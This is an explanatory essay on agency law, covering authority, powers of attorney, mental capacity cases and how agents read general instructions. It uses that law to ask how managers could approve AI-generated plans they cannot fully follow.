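# Authorizing an Agent's Discretion Without Foreseeing Its Choices: Agency Law and the Approval of AI Plans

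## What does agency law let one person authorize another to do?

Agency law lets one person act for another and change the other's legal position. Companies rely on it when an employee signs a contract for them, and families rely on it when a grown child manages a parent's money. The person who acts is the agent, the person the agent acts for is the principal, and anyone outside the relationship whom the agent deals with is a third party. The principal does not have to choose, or even foresee, what the agent will do.

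Suppose a woman signs a general power of attorney, which gives her son authority over all her property, expecting him to pay her bills. Two years later he sells her house for less than she would have asked and agrees to a moving date that gives her lodger three weeks to leave. Even though she never imagined such a sale, it binds her if the document covers selling land and her son kept within its terms. In Texas, according to FindLaw's *Texas Estates Code § 751.051*, an agent's act under a durable power of attorney (one that outlasts the principal's mental capacity) has the same effect as if the principal had performed it. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Power of Attorney-in-Fact to Bind Principal* (2017) gives a similar rule and extends it to the principal's heirs.

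In *Stecker, M. v. Goosley, M* (Olson, 2021), a state appeals court upheld a house sale arranged by the owner's agent, even though the owner herself had signed a deed giving the house to someone else. Mercedes Goosley, who owned the house in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, had signed a notarized power of attorney in October 2013 in favor of Joseph, one of her six children. By early 2018 she was living in a nursing home, and Joseph accepted an offer for the house from a family named Santos. Before the sale closed, she signed a deed giving the house to another son, William, who was living there. The buyers sued. The trial court declared William's deed void and ordered the sale to go ahead, and the appeals court affirmed.

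The case is weaker authority than it sounds. Joseph had bought the form online, and neither he nor, it seems, his mother had noticed that it was a "springing" power, which would take effect only once a physician stated in writing that she could not manage her affairs, and no physician ever did. The trial court relied instead on the years in which mother and son had acted as though he already had the power. The opinion does not bind later courts, and the Pennsylvania Association of Realtors' *Powers of Attorney and Real Estate Transactions* warns that the court could easily have ruled the other way.

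### The definition of agency and its source

The usual American definition comes from section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). It has three elements:

- **Assent.** The principal shows, by words or conduct, a willingness to have the agent act, and the agent agrees. A neighbor who finds a buyer for a car that the owner never offered for sale is not the owner's agent.
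- **Acting on the principal's behalf.** A dealer who buys the car to resell at a profit is acting for the dealer.
- **Control.** The agent acts subject to the principal's direction. The car's owner can set a lowest price, change it the next day, or call the whole thing off.

One element of agency is the principal's control over the agent. DeMott and Tan (2025), in *An Overview of Agency Doctrine*, describe it as a right of control, and a person can hold a right without using it. The car's owner may not know which buyers the agent is talking to, or what they have offered, and still be able to tell the agent to stop. Agency therefore does not require the principal to know what the agent is doing at any given moment. The agent must still obey the principal's lawful instructions, and the principal can ordinarily revoke the agent's authority even after promising not to.

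DeMott and Tan also point out that many people who provide services are not agents in this sense, and that the legal definition need not match what businesses and academics outside law call an "agent".

A Restatement has numbered sections and bold-type rules, like a statute, but no legislature has passed it. The American Law Institute, a private organization founded in 1923 that tries to clarify the law, writes Restatements mainly for courts. It aims to set out the common law (the law that judges build up case by case) as it stands "or might appropriately be stated by a court" (American Law Institute, 2025), which allows some improvement on existing law. The Institute's members and council approve the bold-type rules, known as black letter, and the comments and illustrations that come with them. They do not approve the notes that follow, which are the drafters' own work and give the case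 law behind each rule (American Law Institute, *What is inside a Restatement?*, 2025).

Courts in every American jurisdiction use Restatements, though no court has to follow them. Balganesh (2022), in *Relying on Restatements*, found more than 9,880 decisions since 1922 that mention one, 6,755 of them from state courts. In 2015, Justice Antonin Scalia warned in a separate Supreme Court opinion that modern Restatements are of questionable value and should be used with caution. Balganesh, a member of the Institute, instead criticizes judges for parsing the exact words of the black letter as if a legislature had enacted them, when those words only condense what earlier judges wrote.

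The wording of section 1.01 recurs in court decisions. The definition that the Pennsylvania court applied to the Goosley family came from an earlier state decision and follows the section almost phrase for phrase. In the United Kingdom, by contrast, a treatise now in its twenty-third edition dominates the field, as DeMott and Tan note.

### Authority, powers of attorney and loyalty

Whether an agent's act binds the principal usually depends on the agent's authority. An agent has **actual authority** when, at the time of acting, the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wants the act done. In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), an online teaching text, someone whom a car's owner asks to fix the brakes may order the parts, but the request would hardly cover opening a laboratory to develop a better braking system. How far a general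 instruction extends between those extremes is a question of interpretation, with its own rules. Because actual authority depends on the agent's reasonable belief about the principal's wishes, and not on whether the principal had the particular act in mind, it can cover choices nobody foresaw.

**Apparent authority** protects the third party. It exists when a third party reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that someone has authority to act for the principal. Suppose a shop owner privately forbids an assistant to give discounts of more than 10 percent, then leaves the assistant in charge of the till. A customer who gets 20 percent off, and has no reason to suspect a limit, can keep the discount. The assistant has still disobeyed the owner and may be held responsible. But an agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have it. DeMott and Tan find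 that courts decide many recent cases on apparent authority, partly because outsiders often cannot get the facts needed to prove actual authority. The trial court in the Goosley case also drew on the doctrine, because on the face of the document Joseph's power had never begun.

A **power of attorney** is a document that gives one person authority to act for another. The "attorney" need not be a lawyer and is often a relative. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model statute for states to adopt, replaces the old term "attorney in fact" with "agent" because the public kept confusing the two meanings of "attorney." The Act covers property and finances but not health-care decisions.

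A power of attorney can be ordinary or durable, and a durable one continues after the principal loses the capacity to make decisions. An engineer who is going abroad for six months might give her sister an ordinary power to sell her car. If the engineer then suffers a brain injury and permanently loses the capacity to sell it herself, her sister's authority ends once the sister has notice of that loss. Many people sign a durable power so that someone they choose, rather than a court-appointed guardian, will look after their affairs if they lose capacity. Under the older uniform statute, a power was durable only if the document said so. The 2006 Act made durability the default, on the view that most principals want it.

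Durability is somewhat in tension with the element of control, because a principal with advanced dementia cannot give instructions or notice a bad sale. The Act sets minimum duties because, according to its comments, an agent will probably use the authority at times when the principal cannot monitor it.

An agent's chief duty is **fiduciary duty**, the obligation to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with their relationship. A man who agrees to sell a friend's piano may not take a finder's fee from the buyer or secretly buy the piano himself through a cousin, even if the friend never foresaw either trick or wrote a clause against it. As DeMott and Tan explain, the duty arises from the relationship itself and can apply independently of what the two people agreed. English law lets them contract out of it to some extent, but it remains a strong default.

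### Informed consent, and how it differs

Medicine uses a different method, informed consent, to make it legitimate for one person to act on another's behalf. Informed consent is permission that a competent person gives freely after learning and understanding the material facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* says that the person consents to what another will do to them "under a certain description". That description determines what the permission covers.

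A surgeon who proposes to remove a patient's gallbladder has to tell her what the operation involves, its main risks and the alternatives (disclosure). She has to grasp what she is told, including the chance that something will go wrong (understanding). Nobody may threaten or deceive her into agreeing (voluntariness), and she must be capable of making the decision (competence). Finally, she has to agree to this particular operation. If the surgeon also tries an experimental procedure while she is unconscious, her consent does not cover it, however good the surgeon's intentions.

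The encyclopedia article *Informed Consent* lists the seven elements of informed consent identified by the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. These include the recommendation of a plan, and the last two are a decision in favor of the plan and its authorization. The term "authorization" therefore applies to consent as well as agency, but the patient authorizes a plan that someone has already presented to her.

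The paper *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* holds that consent requires competence, free choice, and an understanding of what one is authorizing. A patient need not know everything her surgeon knows. One common legal standard calls for the facts that a reasonable patient would find relevant, while another calls for what the particular patient, with her own values, would want to know. Under both standards, the information concerns the intervention she is about to undergo.

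Informed consent applies to a particular act and its risks, whereas a grant of authority applies to a power and its limits. For example, the notice on Legal Templates' *Pennsylvania Power of Attorney* warns signers that they are giving their agent broad powers, which may include selling any of their property "without advance notice to you or approval by you". The notice doesn't disclose a price or buyer because no sale exists yet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bioethicists usually frown on the medical equivalent, a "carte blanche" for whatever the physician thinks appropriate, and prefer that patients decide as treatment goes along.

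Agency law and informed consent overlap somewhat. Some patients let their doctors make particular decisions for them, and since 2018 American federal rules have let people who give blood for one medical study authorize its use in future studies without consenting again each time. Agency law, even when it gives an agent broad discretion, requires something close to informed consent before the agent does what loyalty would otherwise forbid. If the man selling the piano wants to buy it himself, he must deal fairly with his friend and disclose the material facts. His friend must agree either to that specific transaction or to a specified type of transaction that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. Section 8.06 of the American Law Institute's Restatement sets out these conditions, though a principal may say that he does not wish to know some of the facts.

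The difference matters for artificial intelligence because an AI system can produce a plan that the people who must approve it cannot follow. Suppose the managers of a hospital group ask one to reorganize staffing, beds and supplies for the coming year, and it returns several thousand linked steps. If approval means informed consent to the plan, the managers need to understand its important consequences, and they may be unable to. A similar problem arises in medicine, where some risks are too complicated to explain effectively and philosophers disagree about whether a patient's consent is then valid.

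Agency law suggests that the hospital's managers could instead approve a power to act within a budget and for a fixed period, while reserving certain decisions for themselves and keeping the right to stop the work at any time. They would then need to understand those limits, which is much easier than understanding every step. But the woman whose son sold her house was protected by more than limits. Her son owed her loyalty, and she could sue him if he betrayed it. It is far from obvious that software can owe anyone a duty, and whether an AI system can legally be an agent at all is a separate question. Without some substitute for that duty, the managers would be granting a power as broad as a power of attorney with only part of its protection.

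## What must a person understand to appoint an agent?

The woman whose son sold her house never pictured the sale, but her signature was valid only if she understood something about the document. Courts rarely have to decide how much a signer must understand, because the law presumes that adults have capacity. They decide it when the signer has dementia, a learning disability or a mental illness and somebody disputes the document, so their rulings show the minimum understanding required. Most of these rulings come from countries that follow English usage, where the principal under a power of attorney is called the donor and the agent is called the attorney.

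### Giving away a power one cannot use

In the 1980s an Englishwoman known as Miss K signed an enduring power of attorney, the English equivalent of a durable power. Some of her relatives objected to its registration. The Master, a judicial officer of the Court of Protection, found that when she signed, she understood what an enduring power was and that a Mr. K would be her attorney. But the Master also found that mental disorder had left her unable to manage her property, and refused to register the document.

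Hoffmann (1988), in *Re K (Enduring Powers of Attorney), In re F*, reversed that refusal. Miss K still owned her property, and he saw no logical reason she could not give someone else powers that she was too ill to exercise herself. She had to understand the nature and effect of the document, but she did not have to be capable of carrying out all the acts it authorized.

How much understanding is that? Hoffmann ruled out two extremes. A donor need not be able to pass an examination on the legislation, but it would not be enough to realize only that "Cousin William" would have power to look after her property. He then adopted a summary that counsel had offered, of four things a donor should ordinarily understand:

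1. The attorney will be able to take complete authority over the donor's affairs, if the document says so.
2. The attorney will in general be able to do anything with the donor's property that the donor could have done, again if the document says so.
3. The authority will continue if the donor is or becomes mentally incapable.
4. In that event the donor will not be able to revoke it unless a court confirms the revocation.

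The list covers the power's scope and duration, but not what the donor owns or what the attorney is likely to do with it.

Hoffmann gave reasons for keeping the standard fairly low, which Martin (2023) sets out at length in the Queensland decision *Lambourne v Marrable*. Signing a power does not dispose of property outright, as a gift or a will does. Many people sign only when their minds have already begun to fail, because that is when they see the need, and a strict test would exclude the people Parliament had passed the Act to help. Above all, the attorney's use of the power was "hedged about on all sides" with statutory protection for the donor. An attorney who suspected that the donor was losing capacity had to notify the donor and relatives and then apply to a court for registration. This procedure was so elaborate that the Law Reform Commission, in *Community Law Reform for the Australian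 Capital Territory* (1988), thought it virtually impossible to follow without a lawyer.

### Three million pounds and no best-interests test

A case from Northern Ireland raised some difficulty for Hoffmann's approach. In 2009 a court awarded £3,242,690.05 to a boy, JG, whom medical negligence had left with cerebral palsy and a learning disability. The money stayed in court, where officials invested it. When he turned 18, the court appointed his parents as controllers, to manage his affairs under its direction. As an adult he ran a business making garden furniture, and he was frustrated that he could not easily get at his own money. Delays in releasing funds left his swimming pool out of use for two years.

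In October 2024 JG signed an enduring power of attorney that gave his mother and a law firm's trust company general authority over all his property and affairs. A doctor had reported in April that he lacked the capacity to grant such a power. Six months later the same doctor concluded that he had it, without mentioning her earlier report.

The Master refused to register the document in June 2025. She doubted the medical evidence and was worried that JG's solicitor was also a director of the trust company. But her main concern was that the power would take a very large sum out of the court's control with, as she saw it, "effectively no protective oversight," and that nobody would be checking the fees. She was content with how the court was already looking after the money.

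Humphreys (2026) allowed the appeal in *In the Matter of JG*. A court had already found JG incapable of managing his property when it made the controllership order, but that did not settle whether he could choose who should manage it. A second psychiatric expert had since taken him through Hoffmann's four points and found that he understood each one. Humphreys discharged the controllership, registered the power and ordered the investments to be transferred out of court on the attorneys' written direction.

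Shortly before the hearing, lawyers for the Official Solicitor, JG's interim controller, had changed their position and now argued that the court should register the power only if doing so was in JG's best interests. Humphreys found no support for this in the legislation or in the case law on enduring powers. Relatives may object that the document is invalid or no longer in force, that the application is premature, that someone used fraud or undue pressure, or that the attorney is unsuitable, but not that the donor has chosen unwisely. On this view, a court has a paternalistic role only where capacity is lacking.

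Humphreys responded to the Master's fears by pointing out that the attorneys owed JG fiduciary duties, that the solicitor owed him professional ones, and that the court could still call for accounts, give directions and order the repayment of excessive fees. This is close to Hoffmann's reasoning, but Humphreys did not weigh the strength of those protections against the depth of JG's understanding. The legislation already set that balance for all donors, and a donor who met the standard was ordinarily entitled to registration. The case was easier because JG's plan was sensible. Humphreys noted that it would have passed a best-interests test anyway, since it offered quicker access to the money and lower taxes. A donor who understood the four points but chose an unreliable cousin would make a harder case, although relatives could then object that the attorney was unsuitable.

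### Foreseeing what a grant makes possible

In August 2023, an 87-year-old woman in Singapore signed a lasting power of attorney, which takes effect only when the donor loses capacity. It appointed her 91-year-old brother, who lived in the United States, to make decisions about her property and personal welfare. Two days earlier, the psychiatrist who certified the document had given her a standard memory test, and she scored in the range for moderate dementia. Her son challenged the document in court and won. The brother appealed, and Judge Teh Hwee Hwee of Singapore's Family Justice Courts upheld the result in *XKG v XKF* (2025).

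Teh identified four kinds of information that a donor must be able to understand, retain and weigh:

- the nature and purpose of the document, which operates once the donor can no longer decide for herself
- its legal effect, which is to put the attorney in the donor's position for the matters it covers
- the scope of the particular authority granted
- the "reasonably foreseeable consequences" of making the grant, including the consequences of giving that authority to someone who may then make binding decisions about the donor's care and property.

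The requirement about consequences comes from Singapore's capacity statute. It does not demand the foresight that Hoffmann did not require, although it first appears to, and the donor's answers help to explain why. The official form included a question about whether her attorney should need a court's approval before selling her home. The psychiatrist told her that her brother would be able to decide whether she went on living there. She replied that she already lived there, and asked why he would want to kick her out. The psychiatrist tried again and got much the same answer.

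For Teh, the trouble was that she could not imagine the power being used in any way that would change her life, not that she had failed to predict a sale. A donor who foresees the consequences of a grant understands that someone else could sell the house she lives in, that she might have to move, and that by then she might be unable to object. She can know all of this on the day she signs, because it follows from the document. She cannot know whether her brother will sell, or when, to whom and for how much, because that depends on the property market, her health and his judgment at the time. Singapore law does not require her to know. It would have been enough for her to understand that he could sell the house, and then to decide whether she minded.

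The court treated her ignorance of her own wealth in a similar way. Her son estimated that she was worth about 17 million Singapore dollars. She had nearly 20 bank accounts, a portfolio of shares, a company that owned two homes, and most of another company with a commercial building. She could name only one bank, could not remember whether she had any shares, and did not know that the company holding the two homes existed. The lower court had said that some awareness of what a person entrusts to another was "imperative."

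Teh corrected this. A general power is a "blanket delegation" that covers everything, so the donor does not need an inventory of their assets. Many competent adults have only a vague idea of what they own, often because someone else handles their money. Such ignorance is evidence about the donor's mind, but its weight depends on what other signs of impairment there are. This donor could not give the day, the date or the year. When asked to remember an apple, a bicycle and a balloon, she had forgotten all three after three minutes. Her ignorance of her assets was extreme, and it was consistent with a wider inability to understand and retain an explanation.

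The son's lawyers had relied on *BHR v BHS*, an earlier Singapore case in which the judge said that a woman deciding what to do with her two properties had to know their value. Teh agreed, because the woman was deciding whether to sell them or give them away. Someone who appoints an attorney is instead choosing a person and setting the limits of that person's authority, so selling one apartment can require more knowledge than putting another person in charge of everything one owns. Teh also suggested that donors who use Singapore's longer form, which allows customized powers, would generally have to think through the range of decisions their attorneys might make. She left open whether they would need to know more about their assets.

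Given the risks, one would expect the opposite, because a broad grant is more dangerous than a narrow one. The rule is defensible only if something besides the donor's own knowledge limits the danger.

### How much detail?

English law has since spelled out the minimum more fully. Lasting powers replaced enduring ones there in 2007, and in 2022 a judge named Poole had to decide whether a man with a learning disability and schizophrenia had validly signed one in 2009. Mental Health Law Online's *The Public Guardian v RI [2022] EWCOP 22* quotes his list of the relevant information. It has seven items:

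- the effect of the power
- who the attorneys are
- the scope of their powers, and the fact that statute restricts how they use them
- when they can use those powers
- the scope of the assets they can deal with
- the donor's power to revoke while he still has capacity
- the pros and cons of signing this particular document, and of not signing it.

Hoffmann's four points do not include the attorneys' identity, the assets or the pros and cons. The item about assets could mean knowing what one owns, or only knowing that the power extends to all of it. Teh's reasoning in Singapore favors the second, less demanding reading.

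The facts described in Schwehr's *When power of attorney is invalid* are close to the Cousin William example. The man's mother was arranging her own will and had been advised that her son should have a lasting power. He spent about half an hour alone with the legal executive who certified it. Afterwards he told his family that he had signed a very important paper, and he knew that his relatives would be looking after his money. Poole held that this understanding was not enough, because the evidence suggested that the man had no idea how far his relatives' powers went, when they could use them or what would happen if he did not sign. Nobody suggested that he had been put under improper pressure. Elliot, who acted for the Public Guardian, explains in *Approach to retrospective determinations of LPA capacity clarified* that the expert evidence was decisive. Because the man's disability was lifelong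 and stable, an assessment made a decade later was a good guide to what he could have understood in 2009. Poole accepted that the test should not be too demanding, and that a donor need not understand every provision or every possible consequence.

Some Australian judges have asked for more. In *Ranclaud v Cabban*, decided in New South Wales in 1988, a 79-year-old woman in a rest home had signed a general power of attorney. Justice Young said that the donor of such a power must know both that she is authorizing someone to look after her affairs and "what sort of things the Attorney could do without further reference to her." He said this in passing, since he had already found that she could not bring the lawsuit on her own and did not need to rule on the power.

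The remark has nonetheless had a lasting influence, which Martin traces. In *Ghosn v Principle Focus* (2008), a judge in Victoria applied it to a Mr. Moussi, the sole director of two companies that held property in trust. Mr. Moussi did not have to follow every detail of the deals his attorney was about to make, but he had to understand that the attorney could transfer control of the companies, even to the attorney himself, and sell their properties at any price the attorney chose. In *Szozda v Szozda* (2010), Justice Barrett of New South Wales described a general power as a "complete and lasting delegation." The donor has to ask whether it is in her interests to let someone do anything she could lawfully do herself, including things she would hate, such as selling her treasured stamp collection or having her dog put down. Barrett used these examples to show how broad the power is, not to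 require her to predict what the attorney would do. She also has to ask whether this particular person is trustworthy and wise enough to have that power.

The Law Reform Commission, Australia's federal law-reform body, compared the English and New South Wales tests in the year both appeared. It recommended Hoffmann's English test for both ordinary and enduring powers. It called Young's New South Wales test "unrealistic" because nobody can know when signing what an attorney will do. It added that Young's test was inconsistent with *Gibbons v Wright*, a decision of Australia's highest court under which a person ordinarily needs to understand only the "general purport" of a document.

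Its main criticism is not quite fair to Young. He spoke of the *sort* of things an attorney could do, and a donor can know that her attorney may sell land without knowing which land, or when. Read this way, the two tests are similar, since a donor who knows that her attorney can do anything she could do already has a very general answer to Young's question. The Singapore donor would have failed both. The tests give different results when the donor's affairs are complicated. Someone in Mr. Moussi's position might pass Hoffmann's test by understanding that his attorney could do whatever he could, without realizing that this included handing over companies that held other people's money.

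The Commission made a stronger case against another idea from New South Wales, where a statute limited an attorney's authority, in effect, to acts the donor had been capable of understanding when she signed. The Commission judged this scheme unworkable, although it is attractive in principle because it matches the scope of the grant to the donor's understanding. Someone would have to determine, years later, exactly how impaired she had been when she signed. Until then, a bank could not tell which of the powers written in the document the attorney actually had.

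### The American rule

Under section 3.04 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, by contrast, a person has capacity to act as principal if, at the time the agent acts, that person would have capacity to do the same thing in person. The agent's power comes from the principal, so it can be no greater than the principal's own. A man in JG's position could not have an ordinary agent invest his money if he lacked the legal capacity to invest it himself, however well he understood the appointment.

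Durable powers are the exception, since they continue after the principal loses capacity. Hoffmann decided that, in England, someone who already cannot manage her property may sign a durable power. The fact that such a power survives a later loss of capacity does not by itself establish this.

The disagreement reflects an old uncertainty about where an agent's authority comes from. One view is that it depends on the principal's continuing ability to act, so it should end when that ability ends. The other is that it depends on what the principal intended, and there is no obvious reason a principal could not intend it to survive. The Law Reform Commission found that lawyers generally assumed the first view with very little legal support. In *Drew v Nunn*, an English case of 1879, only one of the judges said outright that a principal's insanity ended the agency. Enduring and durable powers give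 effect to the principal's intention, but only if the principal has used the right kind of document.

Most people easily meet the American rule, because it requires legal capacity rather than expertise. A retired teacher has the legal capacity to buy shares even if she cannot tell a sound company from a bad one. She can therefore authorize a broker to choose shares for her, and the broker's purchases bind her even though she could not have evaluated any of them.

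### What protection does to the standard

The clearest judicial account of the link between protection and understanding comes from the Queensland case. Harvey Marrable had built a small bakery on the Gold Coast into a large family enterprise. In 2022, at about 90, he revoked the powers of attorney he had given some relatives and signed new ones appointing other people. The relatives he had removed argued that he had lost capacity. They also argued, relying on *Ranclaud* and *Ghosn*, that the more complicated a donor's affairs are, the more the donor must understand.

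Martin rejected the sliding scale, partly because it would in practice force donors to prove a capacity that Queensland law presumes. The more important reason was that the earlier cases came from places where attorneys did not have the duties that Queensland's statute imposes. A Queensland attorney must seek the donor's views as far as practicable, and must give the donor the support and information needed to take part in decisions. A donor must understand the nature and effect of the power, and those duties are part of its nature. A Queensland donor is therefore granting a milder power than Barrett's donor, who was giving someone the right to have her dog put down without telling her.

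Martin's version of the argument improves on Hoffmann's. Hoffmann treated protection as a reason to be lenient about what the donor failed to understand, whereas Martin argued that protection changes what there is to understand. Martin also pointed out that, under the sliding scale, a businessman who realizes that his affairs have become too much for him would be barred from appointing someone to deal with them for that very reason.

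So the law requires a donor to understand that she is giving someone a power, how broad it is and how long it will last, and it requires less understanding where the attorney has legal duties and is supervised. Such protections cannot make up for every gap in understanding. Attorneys in Singapore have a statutory duty to act in the donor's best interests, but the 87-year-old's power still failed. Once a person has lost capacity, Singapore law provides for a court to appoint a deputy, with judicial oversight from the start. Teh opposed a very low standard for lasting powers because it would let families bypass that process. She was equally wary of a very high standard, which would take the choice away from people still able to make it.

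As a further safeguard, the Singapore form requires an independent professional to certify that the donor understands the powers listed on particular pages. The psychiatrist who signed that certificate admitted under cross-examination that he had neither read out nor explained one of those pages, which let the attorney sign deeds, collect money owed to the donor and obtain her bank and medical records. He had explained the powers only "in a general sense."

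## How does a general instruction cover choices the principal never pictured?

A principal can understand exactly how broad a power she is granting while telling her agent almost nothing about how to use it. The agent has to work that out from her words, what he knows about her, and the circumstances when he acts. American law makes this interpretation part of the test for authority, so an agent who reads his instructions carelessly may act without authority.

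### From the instruction to the act

Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority only if the agent reasonably believes, based on the principal's "manifestations" (words or conduct), that the principal wants the action taken. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* illustrates both conditions with a bike store owner and an assistant. In one example, the owner asks for a cup of coffee, and the assistant buys a $12,000 Italian espresso machine on the owner's account. The assistant lacks authority because this is not a reasonable reading of the request. In the other, the owner has said nothing, but the assistant has read in a trade magazine that store owners like their assistants to bring them coffee, and charges a $5 cup to the owner. The purchase is small and perhaps welcome, but the assistant probably lacks authority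 here too, because the idea came from the magazine. This case is harder, since hiring someone as an assistant may itself convey that small errands are part of the job.

Under Section 2.02, an agent may take the action that the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and may also do whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Lawyers call authority for the unstated acts implied authority. In one of Open Casebook's examples, someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the way. An auctioneer hired to sell a man's hand-painted figurines may likewise accept bids for them. In an example from UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that drafts model rules for commercial contracts, a manager appointed by the owner of an apartment building can grant short leases on the apartments without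 express permission.

A general instruction covers the ordinary steps toward a result because someone who wants the result presumably wants those steps too. Those steps can have unwelcome consequences. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a dispute between homeowners and a manufacturer of roofing shingles. The homeowners had hired roofers, who ordered the shingles, opened the packages, which carried the manufacturer's contract terms, and installed them. The court held that authority to buy and install shingles included authority to accept the terms that came with them, so the terms bound the homeowners.

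In 2018, another court reached the opposite result in the case of a lawyer who did a client's tax and estate planning and signed an arbitration agreement in the client's hospital admission form. Giving up a client's right to sue a hospital in court is not incidental to planning his taxes. A single document can also be partly inside an agent's authority and partly outside it. Open Casebook gives the example of an agent hired to buy first-edition gaming books. He may sign a purchase contract, but not one in which the seller, who bullied the buyer in junior high, has slipped in a clause sending all claims about the bullying to arbitration.

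Section 2.02 also governs how an agent interprets the principal's words. If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, the agent may rely on that meaning, even if it is unusual. Suppose a gallery owner calls every watercolor a "sketch" and tells her assistant to sell the sketches. He may sell the watercolors if he knows her habit. Otherwise, he must read the instruction as a reasonable person in his position would, given the context. That context includes the circumstances he has notice of and his fiduciary duty to her, so loyalty affects how he reads the instruction as well as how he carries it out. He can't look for loopholes in her words, as he might in a contract with a stranger.

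The test applies when the agent decides how to act, which may be long after the principal spoke. A farmer tells his agent in January to sell the old tractor. In May a fire destroys the new one, and in June a buyer turns up. The farmer has said nothing more, but an agent who knows about the fire can hardly believe that the farmer still wants to sell his only remaining tractor.

### The horse, the budget and the cobras

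The owner of a menagerie employs a manager to run it and choose its animals. The owner tells the manager, "Buy no more horses," and then one of the horses dies.

The instruction could mean that the menagerie should not have more horses than it already had, which would let the manager replace the one that died, or that she should stop buying horses altogether. Which reading she should follow depends largely on why the owner gave the instruction and what she knows about his reasons. If he was complaining about her habit of adding to the herd, and half the visitors come for the carriage rides, he would probably expect her to replace a carriage horse. If he had told her that the horses were too expensive to keep, he might regard the death as a saving. If she has no idea which reason he had, she should call him.

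Now suppose the owner gives the manager $100,000 to spend "as you see fit," and she buys three tapirs, several tortoises and an old camel. He is disappointed because he had vaguely imagined striped animals, but he must still accept the ones she bought. He had conveyed that the selection was up to her judgment, and she reasonably believed that he wanted whatever she chose that way. His later disappointment can't change what he conveyed. If he could return every animal he disliked, she would have no discretion, and no sensible dealer would sell to her.

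The principal does not have to accept cobras if the manager knew that he could not bear snakes. She knew he did not mean "as you see fit" to include the one kind of animal he would never have in the place, even though the phrase sounds unlimited, so he did not need to ban snakes expressly.

Even if she knew nothing about his feelings, cobras might fall outside her authority because they would change the nature of the business. A menagerie where children feed ponies is a different enterprise from one that keeps venomous snakes, with different insurance, different staff and probably different visitors. The owner gave her money to stock the business he had. A reasonable person in her position would see that turning it into another business was not incidental to that, though this is a matter of degree. At a menagerie that already had pythons and a reptile keeper, a cobra might be just another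 disappointing purchase. (If the manager secretly owned the cobras she was buying, she would also be breaking her duty of loyalty, whatever the owner thought of snakes.)

### Acting as if the principal were choosing

Section 2.01 bases the agent's authority on the principal's wishes as the agent reasonably understands them when acting, so the agent should aim at what the principal would now want. The principal need not have consented to the particular act. The menagerie's owner agreed to let someone else try to choose as he would wish. He didn't know about the tapirs, so he hadn't given the kind of informed consent to them that a doctor would seek from a patient.

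An agent should follow the principal's current wishes as the agent understands them, even when another choice would be better for the principal. If the owner is fond of shabby ponies and knows that alpacas would make more money, the manager should buy ponies. The owner's wishes may have changed since he gave the instruction, and if the manager knows this, he should follow the new ones. The agent acts on the principal's behalf, and the principal remains in charge throughout.

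An agent might also go against a principal's known preference to serve a good cause. Suppose the manager knows that the owner wants young, lively animals that families will pay to see, but she spends the $100,000 on old circus animals that would otherwise be put down. She makes no money from it, and many people would admire her.

She has still gone outside her authority, because she knew what he would choose and instead bought what she thought was right. He gave her discretion over how to get what he wanted. The case is useful because the usual examples of a disloyal agent involve bribes and secret profits, and a rule aimed only at selfishness would excuse this manager. Under section 2.01 her motive doesn't help her, because the test is what she could reasonably believe he wanted. The owner has lost control of his money, as he would have if she had spent it on herself.

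The case is harder if the owner has a history of giving to animal rescue, because the manager might then reasonably think the owner would be pleased by the purchase. But generous donors don't always want their businesses run as charities, and a purchase that would use up the whole budget is worth calling the owner about first.

An agent has much less freedom to consider what the principal would want when the instruction is clear and complete. The UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023) concerned Fiona Philipp, who in 2018 told her bank to send £700,000, most of her and her husband's life savings, to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. A fraudster posing as an official investigator had persuaded the couple that the transfer would keep the money safe. If the bank's task had been to do what she would have wanted had she known the facts, it would not have sent the money.

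The court held that the bank had no duty to hold back a payment merely because it had reasonable grounds to believe someone was defrauding Philipp. A bank making payments is the customer's agent, but its basic duty is to carry out a clear, authorized instruction promptly, without judging whether the payment is wise. Its duty of reasonable care matters only where the instruction leaves it some latitude, such as in the method of transfer. The bank had also telephoned Philipp before each payment, and she confirmed that she wanted to go ahead.

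The decision is about English banking contracts, and an agent with a closer relationship to the principal might well have to speak up. But it shows a difficulty with asking what a principal would want. Philipp wanted to make the transfer that day, though she would not have wanted to if she had been better informed. An agent who is free to act on what a better-informed principal would want can protect her from a mistake, but can also overrule her when she has made up her mind.

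### Instructions that can be read two ways

Agents often read an instruction honestly but not as the principal meant it. The leading English case is *Ireland v Livingston*, which the House of Lords decided in April 1872. Livingston, an English merchant, had written to a firm in Mauritius ordering 500 tons of sugar at no more than a stated price. He added that 50 tons more or less did not matter if it helped the firm get a suitable ship. The firm could find only about 400 tons within his price limit, and it shipped them. Livingston refused the cargo, saying he had ordered a single shipment of roughly 500 tons. But his letter could also be read as allowing the firm to buy and ship the sugar in smaller lots, and the House of Lords decided for the firm.

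Courts have taken from the case the rule that if an instruction can bear two meanings and the agent honestly adopts one, the principal can't disown the act by saying he meant the other. The principal, after all, chose the words and could have chosen clearer ones. In 1893 a New York court applied similar reasoning in *Kinnear v. Powell*, a dispute about where a ship was to unload and at what rates. It said the agents would not have been liable for the ambiguity if the disputed phrase had come from the principal's own letters of instruction.

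When the UK Supreme Court restated the rule in the Philipp case, it stressed that an honest agent must also be reasonable in relying on his own reading. It quoted Robert Goff, an English appeal judge, who said in 1983 that where an ambiguity is obvious from the document itself, the agent may well have to ask the principal what he meant, "if time permits". Goff gave modern communications as a reason to expect this. The sugar buyers in Mauritius would have waited weeks for a reply from England, while the price moved and ships sailed. An agent who can telephone the principal has less excuse for not asking, so the same vague instruction can leave an agent less freedom now than it did in 1872.

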